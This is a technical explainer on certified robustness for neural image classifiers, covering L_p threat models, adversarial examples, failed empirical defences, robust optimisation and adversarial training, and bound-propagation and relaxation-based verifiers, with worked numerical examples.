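# Certified robustness through robust optimisation, and the limits of defining robustness by an L_p norm

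## What does it mean to certify a classifier as robust?

Certified robustness is an area of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The classifier is usually a neural network that labels images, and the proof, or certificate, covers every image within a stated distance of a given one. Many of the methods come from robust optimisation, which here means choosing a network's parameters to minimise its worst error over a set of altered inputs. Networks that can be certified are less accurate on unaltered images, and researchers disagree about how useful a guarantee based on distance is.

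### Scores and margins

A classifier takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, has ten labels, including cat, dog and ship. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually scale the values to run from 0 to 1.

The network computes one score per class from those numbers, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and less for everything else. The gap of 1.5 between the top two scores is the margin. The answer changes once another class overtakes cat. Even a wide margin doesn't protect the answer if a small change in the input can change the scores a lot.

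In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the results adversarial examples: altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong but a person would label as before. Random changes rarely produce such inputs. On MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

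*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only arithmetic to explain how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and an attacker can change each input by at most epsilon. The attacker raises the score most by moving every input by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and an epsilon of 8/255, the shift is 0.96, though no single input contributes more than about 0.0003. If the directions are chosen at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.017.

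The same arithmetic gives a certificate. If a two-class linear classifier's scores for an image differ by more than 0.96, no change to the image within the limit can flip the classifier's answer. Deep networks have no such simple formula for the worst case, and much of the research is about finding substitutes.

### Threat models, norms and balls

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to the input. Work on certification usually assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defended that assumption as realistic, since an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack it, and transfer the attack to the original network. The attacker's knowledge hardly matters for a certificate, because the proof covers every input in the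 permitted set, however an attacker might find it.

The permitted set, or perturbation set, does matter. Researchers nearly always define it with an L_p norm, which measures the size of a change. The L_1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the numbers, the L_2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L_infinity norm is the largest change to any one number. All three come from the formula (|v_1|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p), where v_1, …, v_n are the changes and p equals 1, equals 2, or grows without limit. For changes to a CIFAR-10 image, they work out as follows.

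| Change to the image | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number by 1/255 | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Every number by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The perturbations in the last two rows have almost the same L_2 norm, though one is a faint change across the whole image and the other is a single bright dot. The dot's L_infinity norm is about 32 times larger than the faint change's, and its L_1 norm is about 32 times smaller. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a specified norm.

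The L_p ball of radius epsilon around an image is the set of all images whose L_p distance from it is at most epsilon. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses four customary settings from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models: L_infinity with radius 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes; L_2 with radius 0.5 for CIFAR-10; and L_infinity with radius 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Neither CIFAR-10 ball contains the other. An L_2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 to each number in the image if the attacker spreads the change evenly, but it allows a change of 0.5 to a single number, far above the L_infinity limit of 8/255.

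### Why researchers settled on L_p balls

The ball is a proxy for changes too small to notice. An attack is interesting only if the right answer stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remark in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog does not count. There are far too many images near a given photograph for people to label them all, but if the ball is so small that nothing inside it could alter what the picture shows, every image in it keeps the original label. Szegedy and colleagues relied on this when they wrote that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally alter the underlying class.

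Goodfellow and colleagues gave a more specific argument for L_infinity. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so they reasoned that a classifier should not respond if every value changes by less than that. The argument is sound but covers only changes smaller than one storage step. The customary limit of 8/255 is eight steps, so it has to be justified by how the altered pictures look. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.25, on the ground that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

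L_p norms were also convenient. One norm and one number specify the threat model, anyone can check whether an altered image satisfies it, and two defences tested at the same radius are comparable. L_p balls are also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the ball stays inside it, and optimising over convex sets is far easier than over arbitrary ones. An exception is L_0, which counts altered pixels and which Carlini and Wagner also used in their attacks. If two images each differ from the original in one pixel, and the pixels are different, their average differs from the original in two. Convexity of the ball removes only part of the difficulty, because the network's scores are not convex functions of the input.

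Researchers did not have to believe that the L_p ball captures human perception to use it. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly, and left the search for a better one to later work. Rando and colleagues describe robustness inside the ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition. L_p robustness was nevertheless the convention by 2018. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports that every defence at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, argued for it.

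### The defences that failed

Early defences were tested by experiment rather than proved robust. One of the most promising was defensive distillation, which trains one network and then trains a second, with the same architecture, on the first one's softened class probabilities. It cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, one each for the L_0, L_2 and L_infinity norms, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

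Two years later the same thing happened on a larger scale. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. A defence that scrambles the gradient stalls these attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

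Some defences first passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through that step but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This approximation was accurate enough for the attack to work. Against defences that randomised the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Accuracy under attack fell to 9% or less for the six, with each defence measured without any adversarial training that its designers had combined with it.

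The two defences that did not rely on the effect were forms of adversarial training, or training on perturbed inputs found by an attack. The better of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L_infinity radius of 0.031. That was a real result, but it showed only that the attacks tried so far had failed. Athalye and colleagues observe that one working attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Attacks are heuristic searches, and they can miss adversarial examples that exist, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) see certification as the way out of this cycle of new defences and new attacks.

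### What a verifier proves

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, for a given norm and radius epsilon, if it gives every point of the ball the label it gives x:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ epsilon.

The property is local because it concerns one input at a time. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, restates it in terms of scores: the right class must beat each rival class by a positive margin everywhere in the ball, so the minimum margin over each rival must be positive. An attack computes the margin only at particular points, so the smallest value it finds can't be below the true minimum but may be above it. A proof needs a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum, and if that bound is positive for every rival, it is a certificate.

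A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it also decides every case, with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that never certifies anything is sound. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, the input may or may not be robust. Some methods are also not fully sound. Li and colleagues call a method probabilistic if it has a small chance, such as 0.1%, of wrongly certifying an input.

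*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an early sound and complete verifier for networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The paper tests it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 such units. At one test point, the verifier found counterexamples at L_infinity radii of 0.05 and above and proved robustness at 0.025 and below, so the largest safe radius lay between those values. At another point, a proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. The paper also proves that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with network size.

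Soundness in this sense assumes that the algorithm runs in exact arithmetic. The Reluplex program used rounded arithmetic, and its developers acknowledged that it therefore lost the strict guarantee. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that even a correct proof about the exact network can fail to hold for the rounded version that actually runs.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to compare an MNIST network of fewer than 100 hidden units with an adversarially trained copy. In the 35 cases where the verifier finished on both, the smallest L_infinity change that produced a chosen wrong label averaged 0.039 for the original and 0.165 for the copy, which is 4.2 times as large. No future attack can overturn this result, but it covers only one very small network and at most ten images of digits.

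### Three ways to count accuracy

Three percentages, all at a stated norm and radius, summarise results over a whole test set. A made-up test set of ten images shows how they differ.

| Images | Answer on the unaltered image | Attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | fails | certifies |
| 2 | right | fails | finds no proof |
| 3 | right | succeeds | finds no proof |
| 1 | wrong | not needed | certifies |

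Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly, here nine in ten, or 90%. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks, here 60%. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies, here 40%. The true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%, because the attacks failed on two images that the verifier could not certify. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can only raise the lower one.

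The most robust model in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list at L_infinity 8/255 scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. The 75.28% is an empirical robust accuracy, so it gives an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy but no guarantee.

The tenth image in the table is certified but misclassified. If it shows a cat and the model classifies it as a dog, the certificate proves that the model classifies every image in the ball as a dog. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certification establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Some authors, including Li and colleagues, define robustness so that the prediction must also match the true label, but that works only on test images that people have already labelled. For a new image, the verifier can use only the model's own prediction.

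## Why does robust optimisation give a guarantee inside an L_p ball?

To certify an image, a verifier has to bound the smallest margin in the ball, which is a worst-case problem. Robust optimisation is the mathematics of planning for worst cases, and its methods are older than the discovery of adversarial examples.

### From uncertain plans to uncertain images

In the middle of the twentieth century, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision whose worst possible outcome is best. In the late 1990s, Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui, Arkadi Nemirovski and others turned this rule into a practical method for optimisation problems with uncertain data. Suppose a factory's plan x must satisfy a·x ≤ b, where a lists how much material each product uses and b is the stock. The planner knows only that a lies in some uncertainty set, and a robust plan must satisfy the constraint for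 every a in that set. This gives infinitely many constraints, but for sets with a simple shape they are equivalent to a single one. If the planner's estimate of a is â, and each entry may be off by at most u, the plan is robust exactly when â·x + u(|x_1| + … + |x_n|) ≤ b.

Training a classifier fits the same pattern. The decision is the choice of parameters θ, the uncertain data are the images, and the uncertainty set is the L_p ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as

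min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ epsilon of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, and E the average over images. The loss L grows as the network's support for the right label weakens. Ordinary training is the same formula with epsilon set to zero. Mądry and colleagues traced the form back to Wald and pointed out that the inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Earlier attacks and defences were therefore mostly rough solutions to one of these two problems.

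With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the network labels every image in the ball correctly if the inner maximum, the largest loss anywhere in the ball, is below log 2 (about 0.69). Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, so a loss below log 2 means that this probability is above one half and no other label can be as probable. The objective averages the worst-case loss over images, so a low value also limits the number of failures. If the average over a set of images is 0.07, at most about 10% of them can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more. Both guarantees depend on finding the true maximum.

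### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the maximum has an exact formula. Let w·x + b be the gap between the two scores, and let y be +1 or −1 according to the true class. The margin is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), so the attacker wants w·δ to be as large as possible in one direction or the other. The most that a perturbation of size 1 can achieve is the dual norm of w:

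‖w‖_* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

For a linear classifier with weights w and margin m at the original input, a perturbation of L_p size epsilon can reduce the margin by up to epsilon‖w‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. The smallest margin in the ball is therefore m − epsilon‖w‖_*, and the classifier is robust at every radius below m/‖w‖_*.

The dual of the L_p norm is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In an L_infinity ball the attacker moves every coordinate by the full epsilon, as in the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, and this reduces the margin by epsilon times the L_1 norm of the weights. In an L_2 ball the best move is parallel to w, and the L_2 norm is its own dual. In an L_1 ball the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the dual is the L_infinity norm. For w = (3, −4), y = +1 and a margin of 3, the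 results are as follows.

| Ball | Dual norm of w | Radius | Change that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | (−3/7, 3/7) |
| L_2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (−0.36, 0.48) |
| L_1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (0, 0.75) |

The changes in the last column show that none of the radii could be larger. A sound and complete verifier for linear classifiers therefore only needs to compute one norm and do one division.

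Training is almost as easy. A common loss for linear classifiers is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. It never rises as the margin grows, so its worst value in the ball occurs at the smallest margin:

worst hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + epsilon‖w‖_*).

In the example, the loss on the unperturbed input is zero. At radius 0.5, the worst loss in the L_2 ball is 0.5, and the margin stays positive throughout the ball. The worst loss in the L_infinity ball is 1.5, and the margin does not stay positive. The formula no longer contains the inner maximum and is convex in w and b, so standard methods can find the best robust classifier.

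### A robust reading of support vector machines

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of w. The usual reason for the penalty is that it limits overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, derived it from a worst case instead. They let an adversary shift the training examples, provided that the lengths of all the shifts add up to at most c. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, minimising the worst total hinge loss is the same problem as minimising

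c‖w‖_* + the sum over examples of max(0, 1 − m_i).

When no linear classifier separates the data, any choice of weights leaves at least one example on the wrong side, where its hinge loss rises linearly as its margin falls. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖_*. Splitting the budget across examples can't raise it further, because no example's loss rises by more than ‖w‖_* per unit of shift. When some linear classifier does separate the data, the penalised formula may overstate the worst case.

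This adversary has one budget for the whole training set, whereas in certification each image has its own ball. With w = (3, −4) again, take three examples with margins 3, 3 and −1, whose hinge losses total 2. An adversary with a shared L_2 budget of 0.5 uses it all on the misclassified example and raises the total to 4.5. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 for each example raises it to 5.5. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic for noisy training data, because they amount to assuming that the worst disturbance affects every example at once. Separate budgets suit certification, because each proof concerns one input and the attacker can perturb that input to the limit. The theorem is evidence that robustness and regularisation are closely related, but it does not certify any image.

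### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Deep networks have no formula like the dual norm, so Mądry and colleagues searched for the inner maximum instead. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one step:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(gradient of L at x_now) ).

Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings the image back into the ball, which for L_infinity means clipping any value that has moved more than epsilon from the original. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Adversarial training runs this search on each training image and updates the parameters using the loss at the image it finds.

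Experiments gave some reason to trust the search. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended at many points far apart, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Its best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks it tried, and the CIFAR-10 defence was one of the two that held up when Athalye and colleagues re-examined the field. But the group acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

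A network with three ReLU units is enough to build such a point. Let the input be a single number x, with the original at x = 0, and write relu(v) for max(0, v). Define

s(x) = relu(x − 0.45) − 2 relu(x − 0.5) + relu(x − 0.55).

The function s(x) is zero everywhere except between 0.45 and 0.55, where it rises to 0.05 and falls back. If the margin is 1 − 60s(x), it drops to −2 at x = 0.5 and the classifier errs. Outside the dip the margin is flat, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. In the ball of radius 1, a random start has a 95% chance of landing on the flat part, and twenty random starts all miss the dip with probability 36%. In higher dimensions, a random start is even less likely to land in the dip. A dip that spans 5% of the width of an L_infinity ball in each of ten dimensions fills about one ten-trillionth of the ball's volume.

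### Bounding the worst case from both sides

An attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, just as it can only overestimate the smallest margin. A relaxation replaces the exact set of outputs that the network can reach with a larger, simpler set, and the worst loss over the larger set can only be an overestimate. Hence

loss found by attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ relaxed bound.

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* groups methods for the inner problem in the same way. Gradient search gives a lower bound, combinatorial optimisation gives the exact value, and convex relaxation gives an upper bound.

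The three-unit network shows how much the quantities can differ. A crude relaxation lets each unit take any value in its range, regardless of the other two. At radius 1, this lets s reach 1, though its true maximum is 0.05. The table gives the resulting hinge losses, including for a version with a shallower dip. A loss below 1 means the margin is positive.

| Margin and radius | Attack starting at x = 0 | True worst case | Relaxed bound |
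|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 60s, radius 1 | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| 1 − 12s, radius 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 1 − 60s, radius 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack finds no loss in any of the three cases, including the one with an adversarial example. The relaxed bound proves robustness only at radius 0.4, where all three units stay at zero. The classifier with the shallow dip is also robust at radius 1, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

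Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, however low its loss. Training can lower the loss on the examples the attack finds either by removing adversarial examples or by moving them to places the search misses, and the measured loss can be equally low in both cases.

Certified training minimises the relaxed bound instead. This bound can fall because the true worst-case loss has fallen or because the relaxation has become tighter, and both are useful. The verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's margin over each rival label, and the training loss uses these bounds in place of the network's actual margins. An image is certified when all its margin bounds are positive. A low average loss does not certify every image, so each image has to pass the check separately.

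### Why nobody simply computes the maximum

A ReLU unit is inactive when it outputs zero and active otherwise. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, and finding the smallest margin in an L_infinity or L_1 ball is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of states, or about 10^90 for the 300 units of the collision-avoidance network that Katz and colleagues verified. Their verifier avoids checking most of these combinations by considering a unit's two states separately only when it has to.

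Katz and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that no method avoids the explosion on every network. They considered the problem of deciding whether some input meets a list of linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Searching for an adversarial example is a problem of this kind, because the input must lie in the ball and another label's score must be at least as high as the original label's. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed input, so the problem is in NP.

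To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they translated a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not C" is 1 − C, and a clause with entries q_1, q_2 and q_3 becomes

1 − relu(1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3),

which is 1 if any entry is 1 and 0 if none is. Adding up the clauses and requiring the total to equal the number of clauses completes the translation. A fast method for the network problem would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

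Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction also has to force each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The paper's expression for this step does not work, because it also allows 0.5. The conclusion still holds if we instead require x − relu(2x − 1) to be zero, because this expression is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks to verify. A trained network may be much easier, and certified training chooses parameters for which a bound that is quick to compute is good enough. For this reason, Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is mainly useful when it is part of training. They cite a verification competition in which the best tools needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained network.

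### From one input to a whole test set

A certificate for one photograph doesn't apply to the next one. Wong and Kolter trained networks that are provably robust on training images in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). The verifier has to run again for each new image, and it may flag a harmless input because it found no proof.

Low robust loss in training also doesn't reliably carry over to new data. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter plotted accuracy under attack during adversarial training and found a large gap between training and test images, while the gap for ordinary training was small. They also cite a theorem about an artificial distribution where one training example is enough for over 99% clean accuracy, but any robust classifier that beats chance needs a number of examples that grows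 with the dimension.

In deployment, a system can run the verifier on every input and decline to answer when it finds no proof. An attacker may already have perturbed the image the system receives, but by at most epsilon, so the ball of radius epsilon around the received image contains the original. Mangal and colleagues conclude that if the verifier certifies this ball, the classifier gives both images the same answer. They add that a failed check guarantees nothing, and that an attacker can exploit this by perturbing images so that the system declines to answer. To rule that out for a particular image, the classifier has to be robust at radius 2 epsilon around the original, and the verifier has to be able to prove robustness at radius epsilon around every perturbed version.

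For accuracy over many inputs, Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the usual reading of certified accuracy precise. Let D be the distribution of unperturbed inputs, F the classifier and F* the true labelling. An attacker may replace each x drawn from D with x + δ, choosing δ by any rule, random or not, as long as ‖δ‖_p ≤ epsilon. Then

certified accuracy of F on D ≤ accuracy of F on the attacked inputs.

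If the verifier certifies x and the classifier labels it correctly, then F(x + δ) = F(x) = F*(x) = F*(x + δ), so the attack fails. This holds for every input that counts towards certified accuracy, and attacks on other inputs may also fail, so accuracy under attack is at least the certified accuracy.

The first equality holds because the verifier is sound, and the last requires the true label to stay constant throughout the ball around each natural input. Mangal and colleagues also assume that natural inputs with different true labels are at least 2 epsilon apart. If two such inputs were closer, their balls would overlap and an image in the overlap would need two true labels.

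The theorem concerns the whole distribution, but researchers measure certified accuracy on a finite test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, bounds the gap between the true and measured values. For 10,000 independently drawn test images, there is at most a 1% chance that the true certified accuracy is more than 1.5 percentage points below the measured one. A measured 60% therefore gives a lower bound of 58.5% with 99% confidence. For 500 images, the margin is 6.8 points. The bound applies to the average over images drawn from D, so it does not cover an attacker who can choose the starting photograph and may pick one that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation.

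### Guarantees over nearby distributions

The ball can also surround the distribution of inputs instead of each input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) does this with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions near the true one. The paper measures nearness by the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving its points. In its experiments, the cost of moving an image was the square of the L_2 distance it moved. With a budget of 0.01, an adversary could shift every image by 0.1, or shift one image in a hundred by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The images share the budget, as they did for Xu and colleagues, so some may move much further than a fixed ball of radius 0.1 around each image would allow.

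The method replaces the hard limit on the perturbation with a price γ. For each training image z_0 it computes

φ(z_0) = max over z of [ L(z) − γ‖z − z_0‖² ].

If the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate, a high enough γ makes the bracket concave. It then has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds the true maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the ReLU. They proved that, with high probability, the worst expected loss over all distributions within distance ρ of the true one is at most

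γρ + the average of φ over the training set + an error term,

and the error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of training examples grows. Unlike a set of certificates for training images, this bound extends to data that the network has never seen.

This guarantee bounds only an average loss, and it is useful only for modest budgets. As the budget grows, γ has to fall, the bracket stops being concave, and the method becomes a heuristic like ordinary adversarial training. Even at the level used on MNIST, the bracket was concave for only 98% of the training images. Sinha and colleagues also concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted the bound against test performance.

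The same calculation can still bound the loss around a single image. By the definition of φ, L(z) ≤ γρ + φ(z_0) for every z within L_2 distance √ρ of z_0. Where the bracket is concave, φ can be computed exactly, so the right-hand side is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss in that L_2 ball. With cross-entropy, a bound below 0.69 certifies the image.

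## How is the worst case bounded in a deep network?

A verifier computes a lower bound on a deep network's margin by bounding the neurons' values layer by layer. The methods differ mainly in how well they track the dependencies between those values.

A network with two neurons is enough to compare them. It has one input x, which can vary between −1 and 1, and its margin is

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.75.

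Two separate neurons compute the two relu terms, with outputs a and b, so f = a − b + 0.75. Since a and b are always equal, the margin is 0.75 everywhere and the classifier is robust. The cancellation is easy to see here, but in a trained network thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels and cancel only partly, so a verifier needs a general method to find its bound.

### Interval bound propagation

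Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds of the layer before. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use two rules. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the bounds pass straight through it, and an input between −1 and 1 gives an output between 0 and 1. For a linear layer with weights W and biases c, the method stores each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r and computes

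μ′ = Wμ + c, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The second formula is the L_infinity calculation for a linear classifier, applied one layer at a time.

In the example, a and b both have midpoint 0.5 and radius 0.5, and their weights are 1 and −1. The margin therefore has midpoint 0.75 and radius 1, so it lies between −0.25 and 1.75. Because the lower bound is negative, IBP fails to certify the classifier, even though it is robust. A margin of −0.25 would need a = 0 and b = 1, and no x produces both. The intervals give the range of each neuron but don't capture that a and b depend on the same input.

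This slack grows with depth. If each neuron sums 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the layer multiplies the radius by 10, and three such layers can multiply it by 1,000.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound at the output layer by subtracting one class's weights from the other's before bounding. Suppose two classes have scores a + 1 and a, with a between 0 and 1. If the scores are bounded separately, the lowest first score minus the highest second score is 1 − 1 = 0, which doesn't prove that the first class always scores higher. If the weights are subtracted first, a cancels and leaves 1, the exact margin. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, far less than any of the tighter methods.

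### Linear relaxation

A tighter method lets the bounds on a neuron vary with its input. Suppose a ReLU's input y lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output z then satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. When l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable (always active or always inactive) and needs no relaxation. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter replace every unstable ReLU with its triangle. Finding the smallest margin then becomes a linear program.

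In the example, a is at least max(0, x) and b is at most (x + 1)/2. The difference a − b is smallest at x = 0, where a can be 0 and b can be 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.25, which is positive, so the classifier is certified.

Solving a linear program with a variable for every neuron, for every image and every rival class, would take too long. Wong and Kolter use duality instead. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any permitted solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. They show that the dual has the form of a network run backwards, much like the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training, so a single backward pass gives a bound without any solver. Each unstable unit leaves one free choice, a slope α between 0 and 1 for the line z ≥ αy that bounds the unit from below. In the example,

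f(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.75 = 0.25 + (α − 0.5)x,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is 0.25 − |α − 0.5|. Every α gives a true bound, but some bounds are more useful than others. Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l), which is 0.5 here and gives the full 0.25. The ranges l and u also have to come from somewhere, so the algorithm bounds the first hidden layer, uses the result to bound the second, and continues to the output.

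*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more flexible version, CROWN. It works backwards from the margin to the input, replacing each neuron with its lower line where its coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative. This produces a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input, and the dual norm gives that bound's minimum over any L_p ball. The two lines may have different slopes, and they can enclose curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. For a ReLU, the usual rule sets the lower line's slope to 0 if −l is at least u, and to 1 otherwise.

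In the example, both slopes give a bound of −0.25, so CROWN's bound is no tighter than the interval bound. On a second margin, relu(x) + 0.25, CROWN gives a tighter bound than the fixed slope does.

| Method | Lower bound on f | Lower bound on relu(x) + 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed slope u/(u − l) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| CROWN | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best slope for each margin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
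| True minimum | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On the ReLU networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin, which uses the same slope for its upper and lower bounds. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. A later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes for each problem by gradient ascent and can reach the best-slope bound on both margins in the table.

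### Semidefinite relaxation

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The output z equals relu(y) exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0. The last condition makes the problem hard because it contains products. The method replaces each product, such as z² or zy, with a new variable, so the condition becomes an equality between two of these variables.

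Requiring the new variables to equal the products they replace would bring back the original problem. The relaxation requires only that the matrix of all these variables be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that any matrix of actual products meets. This implies, for instance, that the variable for z² is at least the square of z.

In the two-neuron example, these conditions confine each unit to the same triangle as before and do not force a and b to be equal, so the bound is again 0.25.

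The advantage shows up when neurons combine several inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues consider relu(x_1 + x_2) and relu(x_1 − x_2), and ask how large their sum can be. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 2. The linear relaxation gives 3, and the semidefinite one gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Its gain comes from the identity

(x_1 + x_2)² + (x_1 − x_2)² = 2x_1² + 2x_2² ≤ 4,

which prevents both sums from being large at once. The linear program has no variables for squares and cannot use this. For networks with random weights, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two relaxations grows with the square root of the dimension.

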